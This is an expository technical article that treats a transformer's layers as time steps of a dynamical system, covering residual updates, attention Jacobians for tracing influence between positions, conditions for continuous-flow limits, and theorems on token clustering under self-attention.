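# Transformer layers as time steps: how token vectors evolve through a transformer, and how to trace which positions influence an activation

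## What does it mean to treat a transformer's layers as steps in time?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, usually text, and computes a vector for each piece of it. Almost all large language models are transformers. The network is a stack of layers, each of which changes the vectors and passes them to the next. We can therefore treat the stack as a process in time, in which the vectors are points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the layer number is the time, and the points move from one layer to the next. Each point's motion depends on where the others are, so the points form an interacting particle system.

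Mathematicians have used this view to prove theorems about where the token vectors go. It also helps with the more practical task of finding which earlier words in a text influenced something the model computed later. Both uses require specifying exactly what moves and by what rule.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a vector to each one. "Token" also refers to the vector at any layer. A token's position is its place in the sequence, counted from the start of the text.

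Each layer adds to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and position, or a single feature of that vector.

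Each layer has two halves. The first is attention, the only operation in the network that moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score for that pair. The softmax function then makes the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

w(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d_k) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d_k)

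where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. Position i receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, after one more learned matrix. Real models run many such "heads" side by side, each with its own matrices, and add up the results. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a head does two separable jobs: the queries and keys settle where information comes from, while the value and output matrices settle what gets moved.

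Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the formula, m then runs only from 1 to i.

The second half of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron). It multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does this separately at every position with the same weights, so tokens do not interact here.

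Normalisation keeps the numbers in a sensible range. The common variant, described in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), divides a vector by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) notes that GPT and LLaMA models normalise before attention. In that layout, attention and the MLP get a rescaled copy, while the residual stream itself is not rescaled, so its length can grow. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the last position once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

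### The update rule

Write h(l, i) for the vector at position i after l layers, with h(0, i) as the starting vector. All of the above then fits into one line:

h(l+1, i) = h(l, i) + f_l( h(l, 1), …, h(l, i) )

The function f_l represents everything the layer adds to h(l, i). *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives the steps. The layer normalises the vectors and computes the attention output a_i. It then adds a_i to h(l, i), normalises the sum and passes it through the MLP. f_l is the attention output plus the MLP output. Its inputs stop at position i because the causal mask blocks attention to later positions.

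A dynamical system needs a state, a time and a rule. Here the time is the layer number, so "layer time" is a useful name for it, and the rule is the equation above. The state is all the token vectors together, because computing the next value of the vector at position 3 also requires the vectors at positions 1 and 2. For a text of 1,000 tokens with vectors of length 4,096, you can picture the state either as one point with about four million coordinates or as 1,000 points in a 4,096-dimensional space.

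Unlike a textbook system such as a pendulum, which follows the same law at every moment, a transformer applies a different rule at each step because each layer has its own weights. Such a system is called non-autonomous. A transformer also runs for only 6 to about 100 steps, according to Farid (2026) in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*; GPT-3 has 96 layers. Much of dynamical systems theory concerns what happens after infinitely many steps, and Farid warns that such concepts need finite-time versions before they apply to transformers.

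Treating layers as time steps is exact. The update rule is the computation that the model performs, with "layer" renamed "time", so no measurement of a model could refute it. Many articles also treat the layer number as a continuous variable, give all layers the same weights, or let the depth go to infinity, but none of these assumptions follows from the update rule. Rigollet first writes the layers as a discrete-time system and then moves to continuous time as a separate step. Geshkovski and colleagues say that they use continuous time for convenience and that their results also hold in discrete time.

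Farid, like many others, calls the update an Euler step of size one, after the simplest method for solving a differential equation on a computer. The algebra is correct, but any sum of the form x + f(x) fits this description, whatever the function f is, so the label is not evidence that the layers follow a smooth curve. Whether they do depends on conditions covered in the next section.

Some recent models have also dropped the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large language model that keeps several residual vectors per token where older models keep one. Stack them as the rows of a matrix X_l, and the update becomes

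X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

Here A_l mixes the rows into a single input for the layer F_l, C_l spreads the output back over the rows, and B_l mixes the rows among themselves. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, attention residuals, in which each layer's input is a softmax-weighted sum of the starting vector and all earlier layers' outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a model with a version that uses fewer resources: it sums the outputs within groups of four transformer blocks and attends to those sums.

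These are still dynamical systems, but with a bigger state. In the DeepSeek design, the state is all the rows for all the tokens. With attention residuals, it includes the stored outputs, so it grows with depth. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream, with one vector per position, and do not carry over directly. The simple rule still holds for the standard design, which is the subject of nearly all the theory.

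### One layer worked by hand

In a small example, three tokens have the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses one attention head whose matrices are all the identity, so each token's query, key and value equal its vector. It also omits normalisation and the division by √d_k.

Position 1 can attend only to itself. Its weight is 1, it receives (2, 0), and it moves to (4, 0).

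Token 2 has an attention score of 0 with token 1 and 1 with itself, so the softmax gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The weighted sum of the values is 0.27 × (2, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 1) = (0.54, 0.73). Adding this to token 2's vector moves it from (0, 1) to (0.54, 1.73).

Position 3 has scores of 2, 1 and 2, so its weights are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. It receives (1.27, 0.58) and moves to (2.27, 1.58).

The MLP then acts on each token. Suppose it has a single hidden unit, which computes how much the second coordinate exceeds 1 (or zero if it doesn't), and the MLP subtracts that amount from the coordinate. This brings the second coordinate of tokens 2 and 3 back down to 1 and leaves token 1 unchanged.

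| Position | Start | Weights on positions 1, 2, 3 | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 1, masked, masked | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.27, 0.73, masked | (0.54, 1.73) | (0.54, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | (2.27, 1.58) | (2.27, 1) |

This completes one layer, or one time step. Attention turned tokens 2 and 3 towards the direction of token 1, the longest of the three vectors, while token 1 received nothing from the other two. A second layer would apply different matrices to the vectors in the last column. A real layer does the same thing with thousands of dimensions and dozens of heads, but its matrices are very different from the identity, so other tokens need not turn towards token 1 as they do in this example.

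### The Jacobian of one layer

To ask what influences what, suppose somebody nudges one token a little before a layer. How far do the tokens move after it? The answer, for small nudges, is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives. For a source position j and a target position i,

J_l(i, j) = ∂h(l+1, i) / ∂h(l, j)

This is a d × d matrix if the vectors have d coordinates. Within a position (j = i), it equals the identity plus the derivative of f_l, because the layer adds its output to the old vector. When j is earlier than i, there is no identity term, and all the influence comes through attention. When j is later than i, the matrix is zero because the causal mask keeps h(l, j) out of the formula. Aubry and colleagues take the derivative of f_l alone, which leaves out the identity, so comparing figures between articles requires checking which convention each one uses.

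The three-token example shows what the between-position part consists of. For the influence of token 1 on token 3 through attention, the chain rule gives

w(3, 1) × [ I + (h_1 − a_3) h_3ᵀ ]

where a_3 = (1.27, 0.58) is what token 3 received and h_3ᵀ is its starting vector written as a row. The identity I is there because token 3 receives a share of whatever value token 1 has. The other term is there because a change in token 1 also changes its key, and with it all the attention weights of token 3. In numbers, the matrix has the rows (0.73, 0.31) and (−0.24, 0.18). The MLP then wipes out the second row, since it resets that coordinate to 1 whatever small change arrives.

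So if token 1 starts at (2.1, 0), the Jacobian predicts that token 3 will end up 0.073 further along the first axis. Running the layer on the changed input gives 0.076. The gap comes from the curvature of the softmax, and it grows with the size of the nudge. A Jacobian describes small changes around one input, so a different text gives a different matrix.

It also shows why attention weights alone are a poor measure of influence. Token 3 gives tokens 1 and 3 the same weight, 0.42, but that weight doesn't reflect the second term in the bracket or what the MLP does with the result.

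### Layer time and the other clocks

Farid distinguishes three kinds of time in a language model, which are easy to confuse. Layer time counts the layers within one forward pass, with the weights and the input fixed. Training time counts the updates to the weights. Generation time counts the tokens the model produces. The model samples a token, appends it to the text, and runs all its layers again on the longer text. Each step of generation time therefore contains a full run of layer time, and training changes the weights used in both.

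A result about one kind of time does not carry over to another. For example, when a model gets stuck repeating a sentence, researchers may describe the loop as an attractor, a state the system falls into and stays near. That description applies to generation time, not to how vectors move between layer 10 and layer 11. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026), which looks for chaos in language models, distinguishes "horizontal" from "vertical" trajectories. A horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's vector at one fixed layer from one generation step to the next. A vertical trajectory, the kind that unfolds in layer time, follows a single token's vector up through the layers of one forward pass.

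Word order corresponds to space in this picture, even though people read words one after another. Within a forward pass over a given text, every position goes through layer 1, then every position goes through layer 2. Information can move between positions as the layers proceed, but the causal mask only lets it move from earlier positions to later ones.

The row of positions matters less in some of the theory than in real models. Geshkovski and colleagues study a simplified transformer with no mask and no position codes. Shuffling its input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else, so a position is only a label. Actual language models depend on word order through the mask and usually also through position codes such as rotary embeddings, which many of the models in Aubry and colleagues' study apply inside attention. The particle picture suits theorems about where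 tokens go as a group, but the row of positions is more useful for tracing which word influenced which.

### From residual networks to particles

The idea is older than transformers. *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems* (E, 2017) traces mentions of continuous dynamics in machine learning to work from 1987 and 1988, including a paper by Yann LeCun on backpropagation. The idea caught on because of the residual network of 2015, an image-recognition design in which each layer adds its output to its input. Transformers later adopted this way of adding output to input.

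In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (April 2016), Liao and Poggio observed that a residual network with the same weights in every layer is exactly a recurrent network, a small network that feeds its output back to itself. They wrote it as h_t = K(h_{t−1}) + h_{t−1} and called it a time-invariant dynamical system. An ordinary residual network, with different weights in each layer, was the time-variant case. In their tests on small images, the shared-weight networks kept most of the accuracy. Their formulation used discrete time steps and no differential equations.

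A year later, E wrote the residual update as z_{l+1} = z_l + F(z_l, W_l) and read it as a discretisation of the differential equation dz/dt = F(z, W(t)). Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, multiplied the added term by an explicit step size h and used the theory of differential equations to ask when a deep network is stable. In one of their examples, three points in the plane go through ten identical layers with h = 0.1. One weight matrix drives the points apart, and two that started close together leave in opposite directions. Another shrinks them all towards the origin, so the differences between the inputs fade. A third rotates them and preserves their distances. Stability theory predicts each outcome from the eigenvalues of the matrix. The following year, *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018) replaced the layers with a continuous flow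 computed by a numerical solver.

In all of that work each input moves alone: Haber and Ruthotto's three points never notice one another. A sentence has many vectors, their number varies, and they interact. Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, dealt with this by treating each token as a particle, with the equation

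dx_i/dt = F(x_i, [x_1, …, x_n], t) + G(x_i, t)

F, the interaction between particles, corresponds to attention. G, the motion each particle would have by itself, corresponds to the MLP. A transformer layer takes a step with F and then a step with G, which is a standard way to solve such an equation numerically. Lu and colleagues call the F part "diffusion". The name can mislead, because diffusion spreads particles out, while in later theorems attention gathers them together.

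Lu and colleagues also used the differential equation to design a new transformer. A more accurate numerical scheme takes half a step of G, a full step of F, and another half step of G. They built a transformer with that layout, placing an MLP on each side of the attention, and it beat the ordinary one on all their tasks with the same number of parameters. This result is encouraging, but it only weakly supports the differential equation. The scheme is more accurate at tracking a true continuous solution, and nobody had shown that a trained transformer tracks one, so the new layout might help for other reasons. E had already remarked in 2017 that in machine learning, fitting the data matters more than solving the equation accurately.

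*Redesigning the Transformer Architecture with Insights from Multi-particle Dynamical Systems* (2021) also treated depth as time, and noted that the transformer uses separate parameters for the two functions in every layer. Mathematicians later simplified the model so they could prove theorems about it. The main system in Geshkovski and colleagues' paper has a single attention head and no MLP or causal mask. Its query, key and value matrices all equal the identity, as in the example above. Its vectors stay on a sphere of radius one, and it runs in continuous time.

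## When can the layers be replaced by a continuous flow?

A differential equation dx/dt = v(x, t) gives the velocity of a point at every place and time. Its flow maps each starting point to its position at a later time. Euler's method approximates the flow by taking the velocity at the current point, holding it fixed for a short time γ, and moving the point in a straight line.

x(t + γ) ≈ x(t) + γ v(x(t), t)

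When γ = 1, this has the same form as the residual update, with the layer's output as the velocity. The straight line approximates the true curve well only if the velocity changes little during the step, and a step of size 1 may be too long for that.

The flow of dx/dt = −1.5x shrinks x smoothly towards zero, multiplying it by e^(−1.5), or about 0.223, in one unit of time. A single Euler step of size 1 gives x − 1.5x = −0.5x, so the point jumps over zero. Ten steps of size 0.1 multiply x by 0.197, and a hundred steps of size 0.01 multiply it by 0.221. The mismatch is worse for dx/dt = −3x. Its flow pulls all points together, but a step of size 1 multiplies x by −2, so each layer doubles the distance between any two points.

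No flow on a line can jump over zero like this. Two paths of a well-behaved differential equation never cross, because if they met, they would be the same path from then on. The points therefore keep their order. Residual networks don't have this restriction. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, trained 300-layer networks on functions of a single number. The paths through the layers were smooth and never crossed when the target was x²/2, but were jagged and did cross when it was −x²/2, which reverses the order of positive inputs.

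### Attention first, then the MLP

A transformer layer also differs from a plain Euler step in the order of its operations. An Euler step for Lu and colleagues' equation would compute the attention term F and the MLP term G from the same vector. In a standard layer, the MLP takes as input a vector that attention has already changed. Numerical analysts call this scheme Lie–Trotter splitting.

The order of F and G matters when the steps are large. Suppose F pushes a point to the right at speed 1 and G = −x/2 pulls it back towards zero. Starting from 0, the true flow reaches 0.79 after one unit of time. Taking a unit step of F and then one of G ends at 0.5, while the opposite order ends at 1. Lu and colleagues' layout, with half a step of G on each side of F, ends at 0.75. With a smaller step γ, the results of the two orders differ by γ²/2 per step, so the order stops mattering as γ goes to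 zero.

Lu and colleagues cite a theorem that the error in one step is of order γ² for the plain splitting and γ³ for the half-step version. The theorem assumes that each part is solved exactly, but a network takes Euler steps, which have an error of order γ² themselves, so the half-step version's error is generally of order γ² too. This is another reason to doubt that numerical accuracy explains why their network did better.

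### What a limit theorem requires

Anyone can draw a smooth velocity field through a finite number of layers, so the question of a limit only makes sense for a family of deeper and deeper networks. The updates have to shrink as the depth L grows:

h(l+1) = h(l) + (1/L) F_l(h(l))

Together, the L steps then cover one unit of time. The functions F_l must also change little from one layer to the next, so that they approach a function of the continuous time s = l/L. Finally, each F_l must be Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant K, moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most K times that distance. This guarantees that the differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting point and limits how much an early error can grow.

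Sander and colleagues put these conditions into one bound on the distance between the network and the flow:

error ≤ C (e^K − 1) / (2KL)

Here C is the greatest acceleration along the flow. For a network of 32 layers, the bound is 0.027 C if K = 1, 0.46 C if K = 5, and 34 C if K = 10. A few dozen layers may therefore be enough or far too few, depending on the Lipschitz constant K.

C can grow with depth. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, the velocity changes by that amount in a time of 1/L, so C grows like L and cancels the 1/L in the bound. Sander and colleagues give an example in which the weight θ alternates between +1 and −1 and each layer adds θ²/L. Every layer then adds 1/L, so the network moves from 0 to 1. In the differential equation, the weight moves linearly back and forth between the two values, so θ² averages 1/3 and the flow only reaches 1/3, however many layers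 there are. Interpolating the updates instead of the weights would give the right answer here, because the updates are all equal even though the weights alternate.

Attention also makes the Lipschitz condition harder to satisfy. The derivative in the three-token example contained the term (h_1 − a_3) h_3ᵀ, which can grow with the length of the vectors, so no single K covers all inputs. Normalisation before attention removes this problem as long as the residual stream stays away from zero, where dividing by its length is unstable.

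*Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) states a limit theorem for transformers, in which layers with steps of size 1/N converge to the solution of a differential equation as their number N grows. The proof is the textbook one for Euler's method, and the result follows largely from the assumptions. The same Lipschitz function f acts at every layer, so smoothness across layers is automatic. The function takes a single vector as input, so the theorem doesn't cover attention between tokens.

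Fein-Ashley adds a stability result. Suppose that for some negative λ and all x and y,

⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ λ |x − y|²

The flow then damps any disturbance exponentially. The function f(x) = −3x satisfies this condition, but a network that takes unit steps with it doubles every disturbance at each step, so the result doesn't hold for steps of that size. Fein-Ashley's experiments use synthetic systems, such as a ten-dimensional linear equation, and don't include a trained transformer.

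Sander and colleagues prove that training can produce layers that vary smoothly when the residual functions are linear. If neighbouring layers start within about 1/L of each other and the initial loss is small, gradient descent keeps them that close. Ordinary networks start from independent random weights, so they don't meet the first condition.

### 1/L or 1/√L

Suppose each of 100 layers adds a vector of length 1. If the vectors all point the same way, their sum has length 100. If their directions are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the sum has length about 10, the square root of 100. To keep the total movement steady as the number of layers L grows, each vector has to be scaled by 1/L in the first case and by 1/√L in the second.

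Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, proved a precise version of this for networks before training. Each combination of weights and scaling has its own limit:

| Weights across layers | Factor 1/L | Factor 1/√L |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly varying | Ordinary differential equation | Vectors explode |
| Independent, with mean zero | Vectors hardly move | Stochastic differential equation |

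A stochastic differential equation adds noise to the velocity b: dX = b dt + σ dW, where W is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with many tiny steps. Its paths are continuous but so jagged that they have no velocity at any moment. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) attributes the noise to independent weights. As depth grows, the running sum of these weights approaches a continuous random path, even though the weights themselves don't approach any function of the layer number.

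Evidence is mixed on how training changes the weights. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, measured trained residual networks and found scaling unlike what the usual differential equation assumes. Depending on details such as the activation function, the limit at large depth was a different ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one, or neither. Marion and colleagues mention a transformer variant whose learned scaling factors ended up near 1/L.

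More recent theory does not require individual weights to vary smoothly. In a mean ODE, the velocity is an average over a distribution of parameters, and the units in each layer are samples from that distribution. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) bounds the error by a term of order 1/L, from Euler's method, plus a sampling term of order 1/√(ML), where L is the number of layers and M is the number of hidden units per layer. Because adding layers also adds samples, even a network with one hidden unit per layer can approach the mean ODE if it has enough layers.

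The convergence can be slow. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) lets the length of the vectors grow too, and gets an error of order P^(−1/6) for the best shape of network with P parameters. At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many parameters. The analysis extends formally to transformers whose queries and keys have a bounded number of coordinates. The optimiser also matters. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) points out that most large language models are trained with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Simply extending an earlier proof for plain stochastic gradient descent would give error bounds that grow triply exponentially with the number of training steps.

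### Random attention layers

Most of these results concern networks in which each input evolves independently of the others. In *Homogenized Transformers*, Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) derived the limit for interacting tokens. Their model is a stack of attention layers without MLPs, and normalisation keeps the token vectors on a sphere. Every head in every layer has random matrices, drawn independently from the same distribution, as at the start of training. Each layer averages the outputs of its H heads, multiplies the average by a step size η and adds the result to the token vector.

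The limit depends on two parts of each head's output, its expected value and a random remainder. The expected values are consistent from layer to layer, so over L layers they add up to a movement of order ηL. The remainders partly cancel across heads and layers, so they add up to order η√(L/H). If ηL stays fixed and the random part shrinks toward zero as depth grows, the tokens follow an ordinary differential equation. If the random part stays at a fixed size, they follow a stochastic differential equation, and if it keeps growing, the noise dominates their movement. The same noise drives all the tokens because they pass through the same random matrices in each layer.

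When the random part fades, a stack of different layers acts like one average layer repeated many times. This partly supports theories that give every layer the same weights, and Koubbi and colleagues suggest that the same holds for trained transformers. That suggestion goes further than their argument supports, because the argument needs independent layers that all come from one distribution and, as they acknowledge, independence strictly holds only before training.

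In the common case of Gaussian weights with mean zero, the expected output is zero, so only noise moves the tokens. With η = 1/L they would stay almost still, so the step size has to be of order √(H/L). The theorem's error bound is then of order H^(3/2)/√L, which is small only if L is much larger than H³. For a model with 16 heads, that means far more than 4,096 layers. The stochastic equation might describe shallower stacks well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The bound also applies to averages over the random weights, not to the path of a token in one particular network. Koubbi and colleagues expect the argument to extend to layers with MLPs but don't prove it.

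### Transformers built as flows

A transformer can also be continuous by design. *Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model in which a small network takes the layer time t as input and outputs all the attention and MLP weights at t, so the weights vary smoothly with depth. Attention and the MLP both take the same vector as input, so each layer is a true Euler step.

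The model, whose weights change smoothly with depth, predicts text about as well as ordinary transformers of the same depth and width. Tong and colleagues compare them by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. On a large collection of web text, their version of a Llama model with about a billion parameters reached 9.68, compared with 10.17 for the ordinary version. On Wikipedia articles, a small version of their model reached 22.84, compared with 22.87 for an ordinary GPT. A GPT with the same weights in every layer did much worse, at 36.27.

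After training a model with 18 steps, Tong and colleagues could also read off the weights at 9, 12 or 24 steps and fine-tune the resulting model. An ordinary transformer doesn't allow this, because it has no weights for layer 10.5. The experiment shows that a good language model can be close to a flow, though ordinary models need not be. Tong and colleagues found no clear pattern from layer to layer in the eigenvalues of ordinary transformers' weight matrices.

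### What carries over to a few dozen unequal layers

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer turns the token vectors in Pythia, a family of open language models. In a model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned them by nearly 90 degrees, and a typical middle layer by about 26 degrees. Across models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, as a continuous limit requires. The turns in the first and last layers did not shrink with depth, so a continuous flow cannot replace those layers.

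The directions of the updates look less like a flow. Liu and colleagues found that the updates of neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, whereas on a smooth path they would be nearly parallel. They think most layers do similar work with different errors, which average out. To test this, they trained small residual networks without attention to imitate a deeper one. When the deeper network was a smooth flow, the loss eventually fell as 1/L³, where L is the number of layers. For real language models, they estimated that the part of the loss due to depth falls as 1/L^α, with α = 1.2 ± 0.3. They got this estimate by fitting a formula with seven free parameters to about 200 reconstructed data points, and they say they cannot rule out other explanations.

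A mean ODE is still possible when updates are only weakly correlated. Suppose that each of 100 layers adds a shared part of length 1 and an independent random part of length 3, both divided by 100. The angle between neighbouring updates is then about 84 degrees, so they look almost unrelated. Over the whole stack, however, the shared parts add up to a length of 1 and the random parts to only 0.3. A flow would describe the overall movement fairly well but any single layer badly. Nobody has shown that trained transformers work this way, but it would fit both of Liu and colleagues' measurements.

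Ordinary transformers also have no explicit factor of 1/L. Farid notes that several methods for stabilising training, including placing normalisation inside the residual branch, amount to choosing a step size. As the residual stream grows, an update of the same length turns it by a smaller angle. The effective step size therefore varies with depth and with the input, although the step in the formula is always 1.

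So a theorem about the flow is only a hypothesis about a real model until someone proves or measures the discrete version. The discrete-time versions that Geshkovski and colleagues mention would be closer to a real model, but they still assume identical layers, and a discrete proof may also need a limit on the step size, as the −3x example shows. Tracing influence through a particular model doesn't require the continuous approximation, because the exact update rule and its Jacobians are available at every layer.

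## What do the theorems say happens to tokens as the layers go on?

Most of the theorems are about the sphere model of Geshkovski and colleagues, with its single head, identity matrices and no MLP or causal mask. It has n tokens x_1, …, x_n on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Every token attends to all the others and moves by the rule

dx_i/dt = P_i( Σ_j w(i, j) x_j ), with w(i, j) = exp(β x_i · x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i · x_k)

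The sum is token i's attention output, an average of all the tokens that gives the most weight to those nearest token i. The projection P_i(y) = y − (x_i · y) x_i removes the part of this average that points along x_i. The remainder is tangent to the sphere, so the token changes direction without changing length. The projection takes the place of normalisation.

The inverse temperature β sets how selective attention is. At β = 0, every token gets the same weight. As β grows, a token gives more of its weight to itself and its closest neighbours. Real models have no separate setting for β, so its value comes from the division by √d_k and the typical size of the query and key matrices.

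The weights are the same in every layer, as in the language model ALBERT. The identity matrices are a stronger assumption, because they make attention pull tokens together everywhere, while a trained value matrix can also push them apart. Geshkovski and colleagues describe the analysis of several heads and of MLPs as an open problem, so the theorems cover only attention and normalisation.

### Two tokens

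Put two tokens on the sphere and write u for their inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between them. If w is the weight that each gives to the other, token 1 has velocity w(x_2 − u x_1), since P_1 removes its own contribution. The inner product of this velocity with x_2 is w(1 − u²), and token 2's motion adds the same amount again. Writing out the softmax weight gives

du/dt = 2(1 − u²) e^(βu) / (e^β + e^(βu))

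The right-hand side is positive unless u is 1 or −1, so two tokens turn towards each other and merge unless they start at exactly opposite points. How long this takes depends heavily on β. The table shows two tokens that start at a right angle, where u = 0.

| β | Weight on the other token at the start | du/dt at the start | Time until u = 0.99 (an angle of 8 degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.6 |
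| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 9.7 |
| 9 | 0.00012 | 0.00025 | 466 |

At β = 9, the tokens have little effect on each other at first. The angle between them takes about 456 of the 466 units of time to shrink to 60 degrees. After that the weight w rises quickly, and near the end it approaches 1/2 whatever β is, so 1 − u shrinks like e^(−2t). If one unit of time stood for one layer, a 100-layer network at β = 9 would narrow the angle only from 90 to about 88 degrees. The equation guarantees that the tokens eventually merge, but when β is large this can take far more layers than any realistic network has.

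### An energy that only rises

With many tokens there is usually no such formula, but one number tracks the whole system. Geshkovski and colleagues call it the interaction energy:

E = 1/(2βn²) · Σ_i Σ_j exp(β x_i · x_j)

Suppose that only token i moves. The direction along the sphere in which E grows fastest is the gradient

∇_i E = (1/n²) Σ_j exp(β x_i · x_j) P_i x_j

This is the same sum as in the equation of motion, except that it lacks the softmax denominator Z_i = Σ_k exp(β x_i · x_k). So ∇_i E = (Z_i/n²) dx_i/dt, which means that every token moves in the direction that raises E fastest. To get the total rate of change, multiply each gradient by the velocity of its token and add up:

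dE/dt = (1/n²) Σ_i Z_i |dx_i/dt|²

Z_i is positive and a square is never negative, so E keeps rising until every token stands still.

E is largest when all the tokens sit at a single point. The inner product of two unit vectors is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if they are the same vector, so every term in the double sum is largest in that case. If the value matrix is minus the identity, the signs flip, so E falls and the tokens spread out.

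The energy can keep rising without reaching its maximum, though. For example, three tokens spaced evenly around a circle stand still because the pulls on each one cancel. A proof of clustering has to show that tokens almost never end up in a configuration like this.

### When all tokens meet at one point

For this model, Rigollet and Geshkovski and colleagues give the following results.

| Condition | Result |
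|---|---|
| d ≥ 3, any number of tokens, any β ≥ 0 | From almost every start, all tokens converge to one point |
| d = 2 (the circle), any β ≥ 0 | The same |
| All tokens start in one open hemisphere | Convergence to one point at an exponential rate |
| d ≥ n, independent and uniformly random starts | The same exponential convergence, with probability one |

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero if the starting points are random. The proof of the first result begins by showing that the tokens must settle into some resting configuration, which follows from a theorem of Łojasiewicz because E is smooth enough. It then shows that in three or more dimensions, every resting configuration other than a single point is a saddle, from which some small push lets the energy rise further. Random starting points lead to a saddle with probability zero, much as a rolling ball almost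 never comes to rest on top of a ridge. This argument fails on the circle. Early proofs for the circle covered only β ≤ 1 and β above a multiple of n², but Rigollet reports that later work covered the values in between.

The hemisphere result has a more direct proof. If all the tokens have a positive inner product with some vector w, attention moves the token with the smallest inner product towards an average of tokens whose inner products with w are at least as large, so the smallest inner product can only grow. The only property of the attention weights this argument uses is that they are positive, so it holds for any query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity.

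If n token vectors of dimension d are drawn uniformly at random, they lie in a common hemisphere with probability one when n ≤ d. The probability drops as n grows beyond d and is exactly one half at n = 2d, which is 8,192 tokens for 4,096-dimensional vectors. Tokens in real texts are not uniformly random, so these figures show only that the condition is mild for short texts and strict for long ones.

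The proved rates are very loose. In the hemisphere proof, the guaranteed decay constant is about 1/(2n e^(2β)). For two tokens at β = 9, that corresponds to a halving time of about 180 million units, whereas the exact formula has them nearly merged after 466. Geshkovski and colleagues also prove a sharper result for dimensions much larger than n, where random tokens start almost at right angles to one another. All pairs then keep nearly the same inner product ρ, which follows

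dρ/dt = 2e^(βρ) (1 − ρ)((n − 1)ρ + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βρ))

For n = 2 this is the two-token equation. The theorem's conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − 2n²d^(−1/64), but even for two tokens this bound is above zero only if d exceeds 10^57. In simulations with 32 tokens, the boundary between clustered and unclustered runs already approached the predicted curve as d went from 8 to 128 to 1,024.

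The placement of normalisation also affects how fast the tokens cluster. The sphere model corresponds to normalising after attention. GPT and LLaMA models normalise before attention, so their tokens turn more slowly as the residual stream grows. Rigollet shows that if all pairs of tokens have the same inner product ρ, the gap 1 − ρ eventually shrinks like 1/t² with normalisation before attention and like e^(−2t) on the sphere. At t = 10, these expressions equal 0.01 and about two billionths, though the tokens converge to one point in both cases. Attention with a causal mask produces similar clustering, with differences that depend on position.

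### Several clusters that last a long time

A single point would represent a text poorly, because every position would hold the same vector. In simulations with large β, however, the tokens first gather into several clusters and stay there for a long time, in what is called a metastable state.

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that this happens when the tokens start in well-separated groups. Each group lies in a small cap of the sphere, the set of points whose inner product with the cap's centre is at least 1 − ε. Let α be the largest inner product between tokens from different caps, after doubling ε to leave some room. The condition is

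1 − α − 8ε − (1/β) log(2n²/ε) > 0

It holds if the caps are small compared with the distance between them and β is large enough. There are then two times, T_1 and T_2. From T_1 on, the tokens within each group are almost identical, with squared distances of at most 2e^(−λβ) for a suitable constant λ. Until T_2, no token leaves its doubled cap. The bounds on the two times are

T_1 ≤ 2n e^(8εβ) + e n λ β²/(β − 1) and T_2 ≥ (ε/n) e^((1−α)β)

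For ten tokens with β = 20, ε = 0.01, α = 0 and λ = 0.5, each group is tight no later than time 385, and the groups stay apart until at least time 485,000. As with two tokens, this happens because attention weights are large within a group but tiny between groups, where they are of order e^(−β(1−α)).

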